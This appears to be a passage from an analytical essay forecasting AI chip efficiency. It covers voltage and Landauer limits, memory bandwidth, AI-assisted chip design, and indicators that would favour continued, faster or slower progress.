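Zhu and colleagues argue that transistors a few nanometres across have already reached fundamental limits, including leakage, heat and voltages that have stopped falling. These limits apply to particular ways of improving a chip, and some leave far more room for improvement than others.

There is little room left to save energy by lowering the voltage. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. If its current has to be 100,000 times smaller when it is off than when it is on, the voltage has to swing by at least 0.3 volts. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.35 would cut the energy of each switch by a factor of four. If energy efficiency doubles every three years, that is six years of progress, and the transistors would also switch more slowly.

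The ultimate limit is much further away. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. By Patel and Singh's figures, the B200 uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, about 150 million times as much. But one operation erases many bits. If we assume it erases 1,000, the gap shrinks to about 150,000-fold. A real circuit also has to use more than the minimum energy so that heat doesn't flip its bits at random. If it needs 100 times Landauer's minimum, efficiency could still improve about 1,500-fold, which would take about 32 years if it doubled every three years.

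The 1,000 bits and the hundredfold margin are rough assumptions, and engineers may hit a practical barrier long before they use up the remaining factor of 1,500. But the calculation shows that known physics doesn't require conventional chips to stall soon. Someone who forecasts a slowdown has to base it on voltage, heat, manufacturing cost or memory instead.

Memory may be the most pressing of these limits. If memory bandwidth keeps growing more slowly than arithmetic speed, each new chip will leave a larger share of its arithmetic capacity unused while a model generates text.

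### Chip research with the help of AI

The growth rate could also change without a new kind of chip, as it did in 1985. One possible cause is AI that helps to design chips. Chen and colleagues, from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, want AI to take part in every stage of chip design. They aim to make AI training and use 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. The energy efficiency of AI chips has so far doubled every three years. But their goal relies on better algorithms as well as better hardware, so meeting it wouldn't mean that chips alone had improved that fast.

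This is an ambition, not evidence that AI has already sped up chip research. Findings by Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of chip density makes the next one about 15% harder, which gives some idea of what an actual speed-up would do.

 

If AI doubled the effective research effort once, on top of its usual growth, density would at first double every year instead of every two. But researchers would also use up the easier improvements sooner, so the doubling time would lengthen to 1.5 years after a decade and 1.75 years after two. To keep it at one year, effective effort would have to grow by about 15% a year instead of the usual 7%. A single advance in design software would therefore speed up progress temporarily, with the effect fading over decades, while AI that keeps getting better at research could sustain a faster rate.

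Design is also only part of the work. Suppose each new generation of chips takes two years, including one year of design, and AI halves the design time. The cycle falls to 18 months, and the growth rate rises by a third if each generation still brings the same gain. Even if AI made design instantaneous, the cycle would still take a year, because someone has to build and test the chips.

If a new kind of chip arrives at the same time as better research tools, a forecaster can't tell from the price data which of them changed the rate of progress. The forecaster could compare the new chips with conventional ones designed with the same tools. If both kinds start improving faster, the tools are the more likely cause.

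### Observations that would favour each forecast

A change in the growth rate can take a long time to confirm. If the old rate is known and the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, a change of *d* in the logarithmic growth rate reaches two standard deviations of the accumulated noise after about (2*K* / *d*)² years. Going from 40% to 60% a year is a change of 0.13, which takes about 13 years to detect with the noise of the transistor series and a little over two years if *K* is 0.1. Evidence about the chips themselves can show sooner than the trend whether the rate has changed.

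The thresholds in the next table are rules of thumb.

| What to watch | Favours continuation | Favours acceleration | Favours a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar at a fixed number format | Doubles every two to three years for two more generations | Doubles in under 1.5 years, and still does after the first jump | Takes over four years to double, for two generations |
| Independent tests of complete systems with the new chip | About level with the best conventional systems when it goes on sale | Its lead grows from one generation to the next | No lead, while conventional chips slow down |
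| Share of spending on AI chips | Grows mainly as conventional chips slow | Passes a quarter while the lead is still growing | Stays at a few per cent |
| Work the new core can take over | Enough to make up for what conventional chips lose | Grows every year and includes attention | Stays limited to a few operations |

Prices will be a poor measure of progress in chips for a while. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory will last at least until the end of 2027, and expensive memory could hide that progress. Energy per token and tokens per second on a fixed model are more reliable measures. Q.ANT's commercial systems, due in the second half of 2027, could provide an early test if the company lets outsiders measure the whole machine, including its graphics processor.
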